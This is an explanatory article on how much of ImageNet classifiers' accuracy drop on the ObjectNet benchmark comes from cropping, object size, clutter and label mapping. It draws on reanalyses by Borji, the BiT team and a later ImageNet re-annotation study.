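# How much of the ObjectNet accuracy drop comes from cropping, object size and label mapping

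## What did the ObjectNet study measure and conclude?

ObjectNet is a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects for testing image classifiers, programs that name an object in a picture. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab released it in 2019. Paid workers took the photographs at home and were randomly assigned a pose, camera angle and room for each object. Classifiers that did well on ImageNet, the standard benchmark at the time, were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet. The researchers attributed the drop to the unusual poses, angles and rooms. Others later re-ran the test and traced part of the drop to how software cropped the photographs, how small the objects were in them and which answers counted as correct.

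### What an ImageNet classifier puts out

ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs. The part relevant here is the 1,000-class set used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they collected candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had crowd workers vote on whether each one showed the intended object. From 2012 on, the set had about 1.28 million photographs for training and 50,000 for validation, and its classes included 120 breeds of dog. Each photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows other objects.

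For any picture, a classifier trained on these classes returns 1,000 numbers, one per class. AlexNet, the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, ends in a "1000-way softmax", a formula that turns raw scores into positive shares that add up to one. The class with the largest share is the top prediction. The network has no output for "none of these" or for "a mug and a plate". If the picture shows an object from outside the 1,000 classes, the shares for those classes still add up to one.

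Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-ranked guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues justified top-5 accuracy with the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. An algorithm cannot determine which fruit the label refers to, so it is allowed five guesses. The two measures can differ widely. On the 2010 competition data, AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was 60.3% and its top-5 accuracy was 81.1%.

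Software brings each picture to a fixed size before it reaches the network. For many networks of the 2010s, that size was 224 by 224 pixels. The usual method, called the centre crop, is to shrink the picture until its short side measures 256 pixels, then keep only the middle 224 by 224. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, uses this method for its version of ResNet-152, one of the networks in the ObjectNet study, and lists that version's ImageNet accuracy as 78.3% top-1 and 94.0% top-5. For networks with other input sizes, the two sizes change in proportion. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), for example, resizes the short side to about 1.15 times the width of the crop.

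The crop keeps 77% of the area of a square picture, but only 57% of a phone photo in the common 4:3 format, which loses about a sixth of its length at each end (own calculation). An object near the edge can therefore be missing from the image the classifier receives.

Image preparation also determines how large an object appears. According to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), an object r pixels wide in the original becomes r × s pixels wide when the image is rescaled by a factor s. An object that spans a tenth of a photo's short side therefore ends up about 26 pixels wide (own calculation), however sharp the original was. Training software usually cuts out a random part of each picture and enlarges it, so the same object may appear at test time at as little as a third of its training size. This mismatch affects both ImageNet and ObjectNet, so it cannot create a gap between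 them by itself, but it can make small objects even harder to recognize.

### How the researchers built ObjectNet

In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) objected that most image datasets take their pictures from photo-sharing sites, where people share pictures they like. In these pictures, chairs stand upright and face the camera, and plates are in kitchens. A classifier can score well by relying on such regularities, and nobody will notice as long as the test pictures share them. To prevent this, they borrowed the idea of an experimental control and randomized the pose, the camera angle and the room, so that none of these would reveal what the object is.

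The team listed 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were impossible to move, unsafe, confusing or private, and another 52 that were too rare, which left 313 classes. They recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker chose an object they had at home from a list of ten on their phone. Except for forks and spoons, the app described the object in a few words without showing a picture, to avoid steering workers towards a typical example. It then displayed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and rotated the box from the object's usual position to the assigned one. The worker took the object to the assigned room, positioned it to match the box, which now appeared over the camera view, and photographed it.

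Workers photographed objects in four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom, bathroom), from three viewpoints (from the top, at 45 degrees, from the side) and at 50 rotations spread over a sphere. That makes 600 combinations, but classes average only about 160 photographs, so a typical class cannot cover them all (own calculation). The poses are also approximate, because workers got within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation and some objects are harder to stand on end than others.

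The team received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many workers who lacked an object photographed a picture of one on a screen. The team removed these images, 23% of the total, because classifiers recognize them very easily. It also removed 20% because they came from central workplaces where many workers shared the same backgrounds, and 10% because they showed the wrong room, a face or something private (the categories overlap). The people checking the images were told to reject only clear violations, so that the dataset would not be biased towards images that are easy for humans.

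ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the pictures to adjust any model. The team also put a thin red border around every picture so that people can recognise it as test material if it turns up on the web. Testers have to remove this border before running the test. The maintainers of a re-encoded copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, point out that the border is two pixels wide, although the official descriptions give one. The error does no harm with a centre crop, which cuts off the edges anyway, but it could matter in a test that uses the whole picture.

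### The 40 to 45 point drop

The comparison uses only the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes that have a counterpart in ImageNet, because a classifier limited to ImageNet's 1,000 classes cannot correctly label other objects. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, counted 18,574 photographs in these overlap classes, with 55 to 284 per class. These photographs make up 37% of the ObjectNet collection (own calculation).

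Barbu and colleagues tested six networks that performed well for their time. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, followed by VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016) and Inception-v4 (2017). The two newest, PNASNet-5L and NASNet-A, both date from 2018. All six had been trained on ImageNet, and for the main result none received further training. The team compared each network's accuracy on the overlap classes in ObjectNet with its accuracy on the same classes in ImageNet. This baseline was sensible because the overlap classes were slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so a comparison with all 1,000 classes would have counted that difference as part of the ObjectNet drop.

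The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points, for both top-1 and top-5. Newer networks did better than older ones on both datasets, but they improved at about the same rate on each, so the gap did not narrow over six years. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%. It labelled 60 to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills correctly, but under 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates. Poses and rooms were randomly assigned in the same way for every class, so something about the classes themselves must matter too, whether that is their shape, their size or the ImageNet label they are supposed to match.

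Barbu and colleagues reported a "40-45% drop" in accuracy, which could mean percentage points or a relative decline. If a classifier is right about 70% of ImageNet pictures, a drop of 40 percentage points leaves it at 30%, while a relative drop of 40% leaves it at 42%. The university's own news report, MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*, gives the figure in percentage points, and the ResNet-152 result supports that. Adding 40 to 45 points to its 29% on ObjectNet gives 69 to 74% on the matching ImageNet classes. That is a little under PyTorch's 78.3% for all 1,000 classes, as expected if the overlapping classes are slightly harder. If the drop were relative, ResNet-152 would have scored only about 48 to 53% on ImageNet, which is much too low (own calculation).

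### The explanation, and what the comparison left uncontrolled

Barbu and colleagues attributed the drop to the dataset's controls. They argued that classifiers had been relying on cues from familiar poses, angles and settings, which the controls removed. They supported this with a breakdown of accuracy by rotation, viewpoint and background, a test in which extra training on ObjectNet pictures helped less than such training usually does, and a small trial in which people scored around 95%. They also drew a lesson for network design. Dan Gutfreund, one of the team, told MIT News that the idea of objects as three-dimensional things that can turn and move is "not built into the architecture of modern object detectors".

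The team thought ObjectNet was otherwise an easy test. They wrote that objects were "highly centralized in the image", with little in front of them, and that many backgrounds were not especially cluttered. If that is right, it strengthens their case by removing the most obvious rival explanations. But the paper includes no measurements of object position, occlusion or clutter, and MIT News described the same pictures as showing "clutter-strewn rooms". Barbu and colleagues noted that they had not told workers where in a room to put the object or how tidy the background should be. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the study, listed the lack of control over occlusion and clutter as a weakness, and added that the posing introduced oddities of its own, such as hands holding objects up. In a question-and-answer piece from the same month as the conference,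 Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) named occlusion as a bias they still had to learn to control, and said they had not expected so large a drop in accuracy.

Random assignment allows comparisons within ObjectNet, such as between photographs of chairs on their side and chairs upright. But the drop of 40 to 45 points comes from comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet, which differ in many ways besides the three properties the team assigned. Any of those other differences could account for some of the drop.

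One of these is framing. A person who uploads a photograph of a teapot has usually composed it around the teapot, whereas a worker matching an object to a box on a phone screen is concentrating on the pose. The same centre crop may therefore work for one collection but cut off parts of the objects in the other. The main text of the 2019 paper does not describe how the team resized or cropped the pictures, so readers cannot tell from it how much of each scene the networks received.

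If objects are typically much smaller in ObjectNet than in ImageNet, a network could fail even on an ordinary chair in an ordinary position. Russakovsky and colleagues found that in the average ImageNet class, the object takes up 35.8% of the image area, measured with bounding boxes (rectangles drawn tightly around the object). There was no comparable figure for ObjectNet in 2019, because it came with labels for each picture's rotation, viewpoint and room but no bounding boxes.

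Clutter can also lower the score. Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had confused recognition, which means naming an object that is nearly alone in the picture, with detection, which means finding and naming the objects in a scene. ImageNet classifiers learn recognition. If a photo shows a table, a lamp and a mug, and the label is "mug", a network that answers "lamp" has correctly named an object in the photo but scores zero. Top-5 accuracy reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a network still fails if its five answers correctly name five other objects.

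ImageNet also has pictures with several objects, and accuracy on them depends heavily on which labels count as correct. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators examined 2,156 such pictures, and for 650 of them the majority chose something other than the official label as the main object. Classifiers scored markedly lower on multi-object pictures than on single-object ones, but the difference nearly disappeared when the name of any object in the picture counted as correct. ObjectNet would therefore yield lower scores than ImageNet if its scenes contained more objects, even without unusual poses. Borji thought that they did, though he acknowledged in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), an earlier version of his work, that he had not counted.

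Label mapping is less visible because it happens after the network has run. ObjectNet's classes are everyday names of a few words, while ImageNet's come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and many of them are narrower. Scoring on ObjectNet therefore requires a table of which ImageNet answers count as correct for each ObjectNet class. The Hugging Face copy stores a list of accepted ImageNet classes with its pictures. Scoring on ImageNet needs no such table. Accepting more ImageNet classes as correct raises the ObjectNet score. The score also depends on whether the network's answers can come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes or are limited to those with an ObjectNet counterpart.

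Finally, some ObjectNet labels are wrong, and some pictures are almost impossible to recognize. Barbu and colleagues checked every image by hand, but leniently, as described above. While drawing boxes around the objects, Borji found wrong labels, objects half hidden by the hand holding them, and classes that are easy to confuse, such as sandals and running shoes. ImageNet is cleaner in one sense, since Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 errors in 1,500 test images. But they checked only whether the labelled object was present, not whether another label would fit just as well. When human raters reviewed the ImageNet mistakes of BiT-L, a large Google network in *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), they clearly preferred the official label to the network's answer in only 19% of cases. Such faults widen the accuracy gap only if ObjectNet has more of them than ImageNet.

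The 2019 study could not separate these influences, and for a time nobody else could repeat it exactly. The original code was not available when Borji re-tested the networks, so he wrote his own and ran it on both the full images and the objects cropped to their bounding boxes.

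## How much accuracy returns when images are cropped to the labelled object?

Cropping each ObjectNet photograph to its labelled object makes classifiers more accurate, but the reported gains range from about 4 to 30 percentage points, mostly because the scores on whole photographs differ. Borji drew the boxes used for cropping and found that accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in his own runs on whole photographs, but only 10 to 15 points higher than the scores from 2019. A Google team then used his boxes with other networks and a more common way of preparing the photographs, and found gains of 4 to 7 points.

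### Borji's objection and his boxes

Borji kept the ImageNet classifiers and showed them only the labelled object, to fix the mismatch between classifiers that name one object and photographs that show whole scenes. The other option he saw was to run detection models on the scenes and score them by mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. He returned to detection in *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022), which includes a test made from the 29 ObjectNet classes that also appear in COCO, a widely used dataset for training detectors.

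Borji preferred single objects partly because each thing in a scene can move, turn or change size independently, so scenes vary in far more ways. People cope by looking at one object at a time, and he wanted to give the networks the same advantage.

If ObjectNet's objects are as well centred and unobstructed as Barbu and colleagues believed, cropping to the object should have little effect on accuracy unless the objects are small.

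Borji drew a bounding box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the overlap classes. If a photograph showed several objects of the class, such as chairs around a table, he tried to fit them all into one box. That box can be much larger than any one chair and may also contain the table. His released files, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), have boxes for 172 classes, but his results use only the 113 overlap classes.

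He then tested six ImageNet networks from PyTorch's library: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. Only AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152 were also in the 2019 study, so only their scores can be compared directly with the original ones.

### Two gains from the same boxes

All six networks scored about 20 to 30 points higher on images cropped to the labelled object than on whole photographs. Borji called this the fair comparison in his conference slides because only the input changes, while the code, networks and scoring stay the same.

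The second gain, from the 2019 scores for whole photographs to Borji's box scores, is only 10 to 15 points. In the abstract of the published paper, Borji describes this as recovering 10 to 15% "of the performance loss", which would literally mean just 4 to 7 points (own calculation). But in the slides accuracy itself rises by 10 to 15%, and in the preprint's chart caption it rises by about 10%, so he evidently meant percentage points.

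Both gains are measured to the same box scores, so they differ by how far Borji's whole-photograph scores fell below the 2019 ones, roughly 10 to 15 points (own calculation). Borji noticed the shortfall and found it encouraging, because if the original code was better than his, it would probably do even better on boxes.

In his most striking example, the networks recognised 26.88% of bananas in whole photographs and 70.3% in photographs cropped to their boxes, a gain of 43 points. These figures must be averages over the six networks, because no whole number of correct answers out of ObjectNet's 235 banana photographs gives 26.88%, but 379 out of 1,410 (six times 235) does (own calculation). The preprint does not specify whether the figures are top-1 or top-5.

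Other classes needed less help from cropping, or gained less from it. Safety pins were the easiest class for nearly every network, with or without boxes, and Borji observed that their photographs usually show a single pin in someone's hand. The released code includes the output of an early, unfinished run of AlexNet on boxes. AlexNet's first guess was right for 44% of bananas, but only 3% of French presses, 2% of candles and no benches, and it averaged 14% over 26 classes. AlexNet is the oldest of the six networks, but ResNet-152 had also scored under 5% on French presses in 2019. Something other than framing must be keeping scores low for classes like these.

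### Why his whole-photograph scores were low

Borji suspected that Barbu and colleagues had normalised the pictures differently or had used test-time augmentation, which he had not used. Test-time augmentation means running the network on several altered copies of each picture, such as rotated, rescaled or cropped ones, and combining the outputs.

His code suggests a simpler reason. His script for testing damaged pictures defines three ways of preparing a photograph. "Box" cuts out the labelled object and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. "Full" resizes the whole photograph to 224 by 224. "Crop" keeps the middle 224 by 224 pixels without shrinking the photograph first, so only a small patch of a large photograph remains. None of these is the standard centre crop, which keeps the photograph's proportions.

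Squeezing a 4:3 photograph into a square makes everything in it a quarter narrower along the long side, so round plates become ovals. Objects also end up smaller than with a centre crop, because the long side is scaled to 224 pixels instead of 341 and the short side to 224 instead of 256. Each object covers only 57% of the area it would cover after a centre crop (own calculation). However, squeezing keeps the edges of the photograph, so it helps when the object is near the edge and hurts when the object is small or has a distinctive shape.

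Squeezing need not hurt accuracy if a network was trained on squeezed pictures. *Big Transfer (BiT)*, for example, normally squeezes pictures both in the final round of training and in testing. Borji used ready-made networks from PyTorch and did not retrain them.

Smaller details of the code may have lowered the scores further. The code shrinks images with the image library's default method. A crude method loses more detail the more it shrinks a picture, so it would affect whole photographs more than boxes. The prediction function also does not remove ObjectNet's red border, although little of a two-pixel line should remain after shrinking. The code averages accuracy over classes rather than photographs, so a class with 55 photographs counts as much as one with 284. If Barbu and colleagues averaged differently, this could shift the scores for both whole photographs and boxes relative to the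 2019 scores, but it cannot explain a difference between the two.

Squeezing whole images into a square probably explains part of the shortfall, but it is unclear how much without running the same code with a centre crop. The scores for images cropped to the box may also be too low, because the code squeezes those crops into a square too. An upright broom in a tall, narrow box, for example, becomes much wider relative to its height.

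### Would a 30-point gain carry over to the original test?

Borji also estimated what would happen if the original 2019 code ran on his boxes. He assumed that accuracy would rise by at most 30 points and concluded that a gap of "at least 15%" would remain between ImageNet and ObjectNet. But subtracting 30 from a gap of 40 to 45 points leaves 10 to 15, so the gap could be as small as 10 points. If accuracy rose by 25 points, as he assumes elsewhere in the preprint, 15 to 20 would remain (own calculation).

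A bigger problem is that the gain may not carry over to other tests. Borji's networks gained 20 to 30 points from a low starting point. If part of that gain only made up for squeezed photographs, adding 30 points to the scores from a test that never squeezed them would count the same improvement twice. Borji's results directly support the smaller gain of 10 to 15 points, which would reduce the original gap to 25 to 35 points (own calculation).

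*Big Transfer (BiT)* offers a way to check this, because the Google team tested its networks on ObjectNet both with and without Borji's boxes. For whole photographs, the team shrank the short side to 512 pixels and took a larger centre crop of 480 by 480 pixels. The networks are variants of ResNet, the family that includes ResNet-152, and come in five sizes, each with three versions trained on different data. BiT-S was trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs as the networks of the 2019 study, BiT-M on the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million, and BiT-L on about 300 million photographs with automatically assigned labels. The table gives the results for the largest size.

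| Version | Centre crop, top-1 | Box, top-1 | Gain in points | Share of errors removed (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 36.0% | 41.6% | 5.6 | 9% |
| BiT-M | 47.0% | 52.8% | 5.8 | 11% |
| BiT-L | 58.7% | 63.8% | 5.1 | 12% |

The other network sizes gained about as much. For 14 of the 15 networks, cropping to the labelled object raised top-1 accuracy by 4.3 to 6.9 points and top-5 accuracy by 5.1 to 8.5 points (own calculation). The remaining network appears to lose 5.5 points, but this is probably a copying error in the paper, because its top-1 and top-5 scores on whole photographs are identical to those of a network three times as wide.

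In percentage points, there is little sign that stronger networks gain less top-1 accuracy from boxes, even though they should cope better with small objects and crowded scenes. BiT-L starts almost 23 points above BiT-S and gains only half a point less. It also has fewer errors to correct, and boxes remove a larger share of them. The top-5 gain falls more, from 7.4 points for BiT-S to 5.1 for BiT-L, but BiT-L already gets 80% of the photographs right by that measure. On both measures, more training data raised accuracy far more than boxes did.

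The top-5 scores also show that Borji's gain was so much larger because his whole-photograph scores were unusually low. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding*, an online table of results, gives 61.5% for his ResNet-152 on boxes, which is within the 58.7 to 64.4% range of the five BiT-S networks on the same boxes. On whole photographs, the BiT-S networks score 51.8 to 57.0%, but Borji's ResNet-152 must have scored only about 32 to 42% if it gained 20 to 30 points in top-5 accuracy (own calculation). That gain should therefore not be applied to a test that uses a normal centre crop.

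That still leaves a difference between BiT's gain of 4 to 7 points and the 10 to 15 points that Borji found relative to 2019. BiT's larger input images may explain some of it. An object that spans a tenth of a photograph's short side is about 26 pixels wide in a standard centre crop but 51 in BiT's, so BiT gets more pixels of the object even without cropping to a box. BiT's crop also keeps more of the scene, 66% of a 4:3 photograph instead of 57% (own calculations). If the 2019 networks used standard image preparation, they had neither advantage and could therefore have gained more from boxes.

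Either way, most of the gap remains. The largest BiT-S network scores 81.3% on ImageNet, about 45 points above its ObjectNet score with a centre crop and 40 points above its score when images are cropped to the object's bounding box (own calculation). Both gaps are slightly overstated, because 81.3% is the accuracy for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the classes shared with ObjectNet are a little harder.

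### Damaged and manipulated pictures

Borji also found higher accuracy on boxes than on whole photographs in two tests with damaged pictures. In one, he applied 14 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to 1,130 ObjectNet photographs, ten per class. In the other, he used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount in whichever direction most increases the network's error. These results do not prove that boxes protect against damage, because accuracy on undamaged pictures was also 20 to 30 points higher on boxes. For example, if damage cut accuracy from 30% to 15% on whole photographs and from 60% to 30% on boxes, boxes would still score twice as high even though both scores had halved. Borji's code also favours boxes because it resizes each picture before damaging it. The same blur is therefore applied to an object that fills the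 frame and to one only 30 pixels wide, and it wipes out much more of the small one.

### What happens when ImageNet is cropped too

Borji and the BiT team cropped only ObjectNet, which can be misleading because the gap is the difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy. If cropping also raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points, a 5-point gain on ObjectNet would not narrow the gap. If cropping lowered ImageNet accuracy, the gap would shrink by more than the ObjectNet gain, but partly because the networks did worse on ImageNet.

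The proper control is to crop each ImageNet photograph to its officially labelled object and test the same networks on the ImageNet and ObjectNet crops. This is feasible because ImageNet's organisers published boxes around labelled objects for the competition.

A more recent experiment comes fairly close to answering this question. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-labelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and drew boxes around the objects that a viewer notices at once. A third of the photographs received more than one label. The paper also estimates how many ObjectNet labels are wrong, and it tests eight models on images cropped to the ImageNet boxes.

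The 96,051 crops covered a third of the photograph on average. One test used only the crop of the largest object in each photograph, and another used every crop. The team also enlarged crops in all four directions as far as possible without touching another box. It excluded objects whose boxes already overlapped, leaving 38,628 crops. The enlarged crops covered 82% of the photograph on average.

On ImageNet, cropping to the largest object lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 11.0 points compared with the whole photograph. The loss was 15.7 to 33.5 points over all crops and 9.6 to 13.6 points for widened crops. At first sight, this is the opposite of cropping's effect on ObjectNet, where it raises accuracy.

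But cropping also changes the scoring. For a whole photograph, a model is right if it names any of the labelled objects, so "keyboard", "mouse" or "phone" would each be correct for a desk with all three. For a crop, it has to name the one object in the box. A crop can therefore score lower even if the model recognises that object just as well.

The paper's appendix has the data to estimate the size of this effect. For photographs with several labels, it lists how often each model's answer for the whole photograph matches the largest object. EVA-02, the most accurate of the eight models on whole photographs, matches it in 58.8% of them. On photographs with one label, EVA-02 is right 91.5% of the time. Averaging the two figures, weighted by the number of photographs, gives 80.2%, which is EVA-02's whole-photograph accuracy if only the largest object counts. This is almost the same as its 80.6%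 accuracy on the crops. The next table repeats the calculation for the other models.

| Model | Whole photograph, any label counts | Whole photograph, only the largest object counts (own calculation) | Crop of the largest object | All crops | Widened crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 75.4% | 65.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| SigLIP | 88.0% | 77.6% | 81.3% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 88.5% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 69.2% | 78.0% |
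| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 78.5% | 82.2% | 71.4% | 78.9% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 55.4% | 74.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 77.6% | 79.6% | 63.7% | 76.7% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 90.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 59.1% | 77.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 80.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% | 77.8% |

When whole photographs and crops are both scored by the stricter rule, cropping to the largest object no longer lowers accuracy. It makes almost no difference to EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02, adds 1 to 2 points for DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2, and adds 3 to 4 points for Gemma 4 and the three SigLIP models. Gemma 4 is a general-purpose text-and-image model, and the SigLIP models learned by matching pictures to captions. The other four rely more heavily on ImageNet's training photographs. These estimates are approximate because the whole-photograph scores differ by up to half a point between parts of the paper, and some objects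 have several valid labels. But the apparent loss of 5.6 to 11.0 points seems to come mainly from the change in scoring.

Losses are larger over all crops partly because many of the crops show minor objects that take up little of the photograph, and enlarging them cannot add detail that the camera did not record. Volkov and colleagues also point out that training on whole ImageNet photographs gives classifiers few examples of small, tightly cropped objects. EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2, the two most accurate models on whole photographs, lose over 30 points, while Gemma 4, the least accurate, loses 16.

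Models score 6 to 20 points higher on widened crops than on the full set of crops (own calculation). The team attributes this gain to the extra surroundings, but some of it must come from the choice of objects, since the widened set leaves out objects that overlap with others. A cleaner comparison would test tight and widened crops of the same 38,628 objects.

### Why the ImageNet losses cannot be subtracted from Borji's gains

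The results of the two experiments cannot be combined, for example by adding a 10-point gain on ObjectNet to a 10-point loss on ImageNet and concluding that boxes close 20 points of the gap. The change in scoring in the ImageNet experiment is enough to rule this out. Borji's ObjectNet gains involve no such change, because each photograph has one label both before and after cropping.

The models also differ. Borji's six networks date from the 2010s and had plenty of room to improve on ObjectNet. The 2026 models, apart from Gemma 4, already get about nine in ten ImageNet photographs right, so a better view of the object cannot add much. Borji also tried to fit all objects of the labelled class into one box, while Volkov and colleagues drew separate boxes with a moderate margin and combined objects only in groups of five or more. The results of Volkov and colleagues cover all 1,000 ImageNet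 classes, not just the household objects that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet.

Finally, the official ImageNet label often names an object other than the largest one in the image. ImageNet networks have learned which object in a photograph tends to be the labelled one, and they would score lower if only the largest object counted as correct. The 2019 comparison used the official labels, so cropping to the officially labelled objects could give a different result from cropping to the largest ones.

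The ImageNet experiment is still a rough guide. Cropping to a prominent object changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than about 4 points in either direction when the scoring was the same. If that holds for older networks on the household classes, most of the gain from cropping ObjectNet images to their boxes would be a real narrowing of the gap, about 5 points for BiT and perhaps 10 to 15 for the networks of 2019.

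### What a box changes

A box crop restores objects that the centre crop had cut off, enlarges the labelled object, and removes most of the other objects that the network might predict instead. An object that spans a tenth of the photograph's short side grows from 26 pixels to as many as 224 (own calculation). The gain from boxes is the sum of these effects. Borji's box results alone don't show how much each contributes, although he also used the boxes to measure object size.

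Cropping to the box also removes most of the room. In ImageNet, the surroundings often help identify the object. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin, one at what looks like a festival and one on a beach. The first is probably body paint and the second sunscreen, but without the background each could be either. ObjectNet's rooms were assigned at random, so they help much less and can mislead. That may be one reason why cropping raises accuracy more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

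Borji called context a "two-edge sword" and tested its effect with 1,000 COCO photographs from ten classes. He trained three copies of ResNet-18, a small network, on 700 of them. One copy was trained on whole photographs, one on boxes cropped around the objects, and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. After testing on the other 300 photographs, he concluded that it is best to limit the picture to the object as far as possible, but added that larger experiments would have to confirm this. He tested each network on the same kind of picture it was trained on. Networks trained on whole ImageNet photographs and then tested on ObjectNet boxes don't have that match, so they may depend more on an object's surroundings.

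Cropping removes the room around the object, which makes the gain from boxes harder to interpret, because background was one of the three properties that Barbu and colleagues randomised. If a network fails to recognise a hammer because it is lying in a bathroom, a box may correct the mistake, but this is the kind of mistake they had in mind. Some of the accuracy that returns with boxes may therefore support their explanation. Cropping barely changes the other two properties, rotation and viewpoint, since an upside-down chair photographed from above looks the same in its box.

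## Do classifiers fail because the objects are small or because the scenes are cluttered?

Small object size probably reduces classifiers' accuracy on ObjectNet more than clutter does, although most of the evidence is indirect. Many networks do better on enlarged ObjectNet photographs, even though every neighbouring object stays in view. By an automatic count, ObjectNet's photographs also contain barely more objects than ImageNet's. Cropping to a box around the object improves accuracy too, but this doesn't show whether size or clutter matters more, because cropping both makes the object larger in the frame and removes some of its surroundings.

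### What each problem does to a network

A roughly square mug that fills 5% of a 1080 by 1920 pixel phone photo is about 322 pixels wide. The 5% is an example, not a measured average. The table shows what is left of the mug in a 224 by 224 input if it sits near the middle of the photo (own calculations).

| Preparation | Share of the photo kept | Width of the mug in pixels | Mug's share of the input |
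|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo squeezed into a square | 100% | 67 by 38, equivalent to about 50 | 5% |
| Centre crop | 43% | 76 | 12% |
| Crop to the mug's bounding box | 5% | 224 | 100% |

The centre crop shows a larger mug than squeezing does, but it discards more than half of the photo. Along the long side it keeps only the middle 945 of 1,920 pixels, so it cuts off part of the mug if the mug's centre is more than 311 pixels from the middle (own calculation). Long, narrow photos like this one are common in ObjectNet, whose formats are 2:3 and 9:16 according to *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023).

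Small size can cause errors because shrinking an object destroys detail, such as the handle of a mug or the slots of a toaster, and because objects at that size were rare in the training images. The box crop solves both problems here, since the original photo has 322 pixels of detail across the mug and the network's input is only 224 pixels wide.

Clutter causes a different kind of error, in which the network predicts "lamp" because there is a lamp beside the mug. Even if the network has also detected the mug, a high probability for "lamp" leaves less for "mug".

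Small objects and cluttered scenes make each other worse. In its last steps, a ResNet divides a 224 by 224 pixel input into a 7 by 7 grid, computes 2,048 numbers for each position, and averages them over the grid before choosing a class. After a centre crop, the mug covers about 12% of that grid, so the table, wall and lamp account for most of the average. This is a simplification, because each position also uses information from the area around it. If the mug filled the frame, the same lamp beside it would do little harm.

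### How large the objects are

Borji used his boxes to compare object scale (the fraction of the image that the labelled object takes up) in ObjectNet and ImageNet. He published the two distributions as charts in an appendix, without averages, so the difference is hard to quantify. Where he drew one box around a group of objects, the box overstates the size of each object.

For ImageNet, at least, Russakovsky and colleagues measured the average object scale, which is 35.8% of the image area. An object of that scale is about 153 pixels wide after a centre crop of a square photo, twice the width of the mug in the example (own calculation). In his preprint, Borji noted that objects tend to be smaller in detection datasets than in recognition datasets, and he thought ObjectNet had more in common with detection datasets. His size comparison describes datasets such as COCO and does not measure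 the objects in ObjectNet.

### Why training makes networks sensitive to size

Convolutional networks, the type used in all the ObjectNet tests described so far, do not automatically recognize a mug at different sizes. They have to learn this from examples, so their performance depends on the object sizes in the training images.

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* works out what those sizes are. The random region that training software cuts out and enlarges usually covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph. For a square photograph, the width of an object at test time, divided by its width in training, is

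1.15 × √(share of the photograph that the training region covers).

The factor 1.15 comes from shrinking test photographs to 256 pixels rather than 224. If the training region covers a quarter of the photograph, the object is about 0.57 times as wide in testing as it was in training. The average ratio over all regions is 0.80.

If this mismatch matters, enlarging test images by a factor of about 1.25 should help, because that cancels out the average ratio of 0.80. Enlarging them did help a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, which got 77.0% of ImageNet photographs right when tested at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288, the best of the eight sizes the team reported. After the team also retrained the last layers for larger images, the network reached 79.8% at 320 pixels.

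Doubling the test size from 224 to 448 pixels lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but reducing it to 128 lowered accuracy by 11.6 (own calculation). Networks therefore seem to lose much less accuracy when objects are too large than when they are too small. If ObjectNet's objects are smaller than ImageNet's, the same network will lose more accuracy on them.

However, part of the loss at 128 pixels occurs because smaller inputs give the network a smaller grid to average over, not because the objects are smaller. At 64 pixels, for example, the grid shrinks from 7 by 7 to 2 by 2, and the share of zeros among the averaged numbers rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. The final layers were not trained on averages with so many zeros.

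### Experiments that change the size but not the clutter

The cleanest way to test the effect of object size is to build pictures in which only size varies. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* does this with 614 objects from 62 ImageNet classes, cut out of photographs and pasted onto nature photographs that had no prominent objects of their own. For the size test, each object stood upright in the centre and covered between 1% and 100% of the picture, in steps of one percentage point. The resulting 92,884 pictures were released as part of a dataset called SI-Score.

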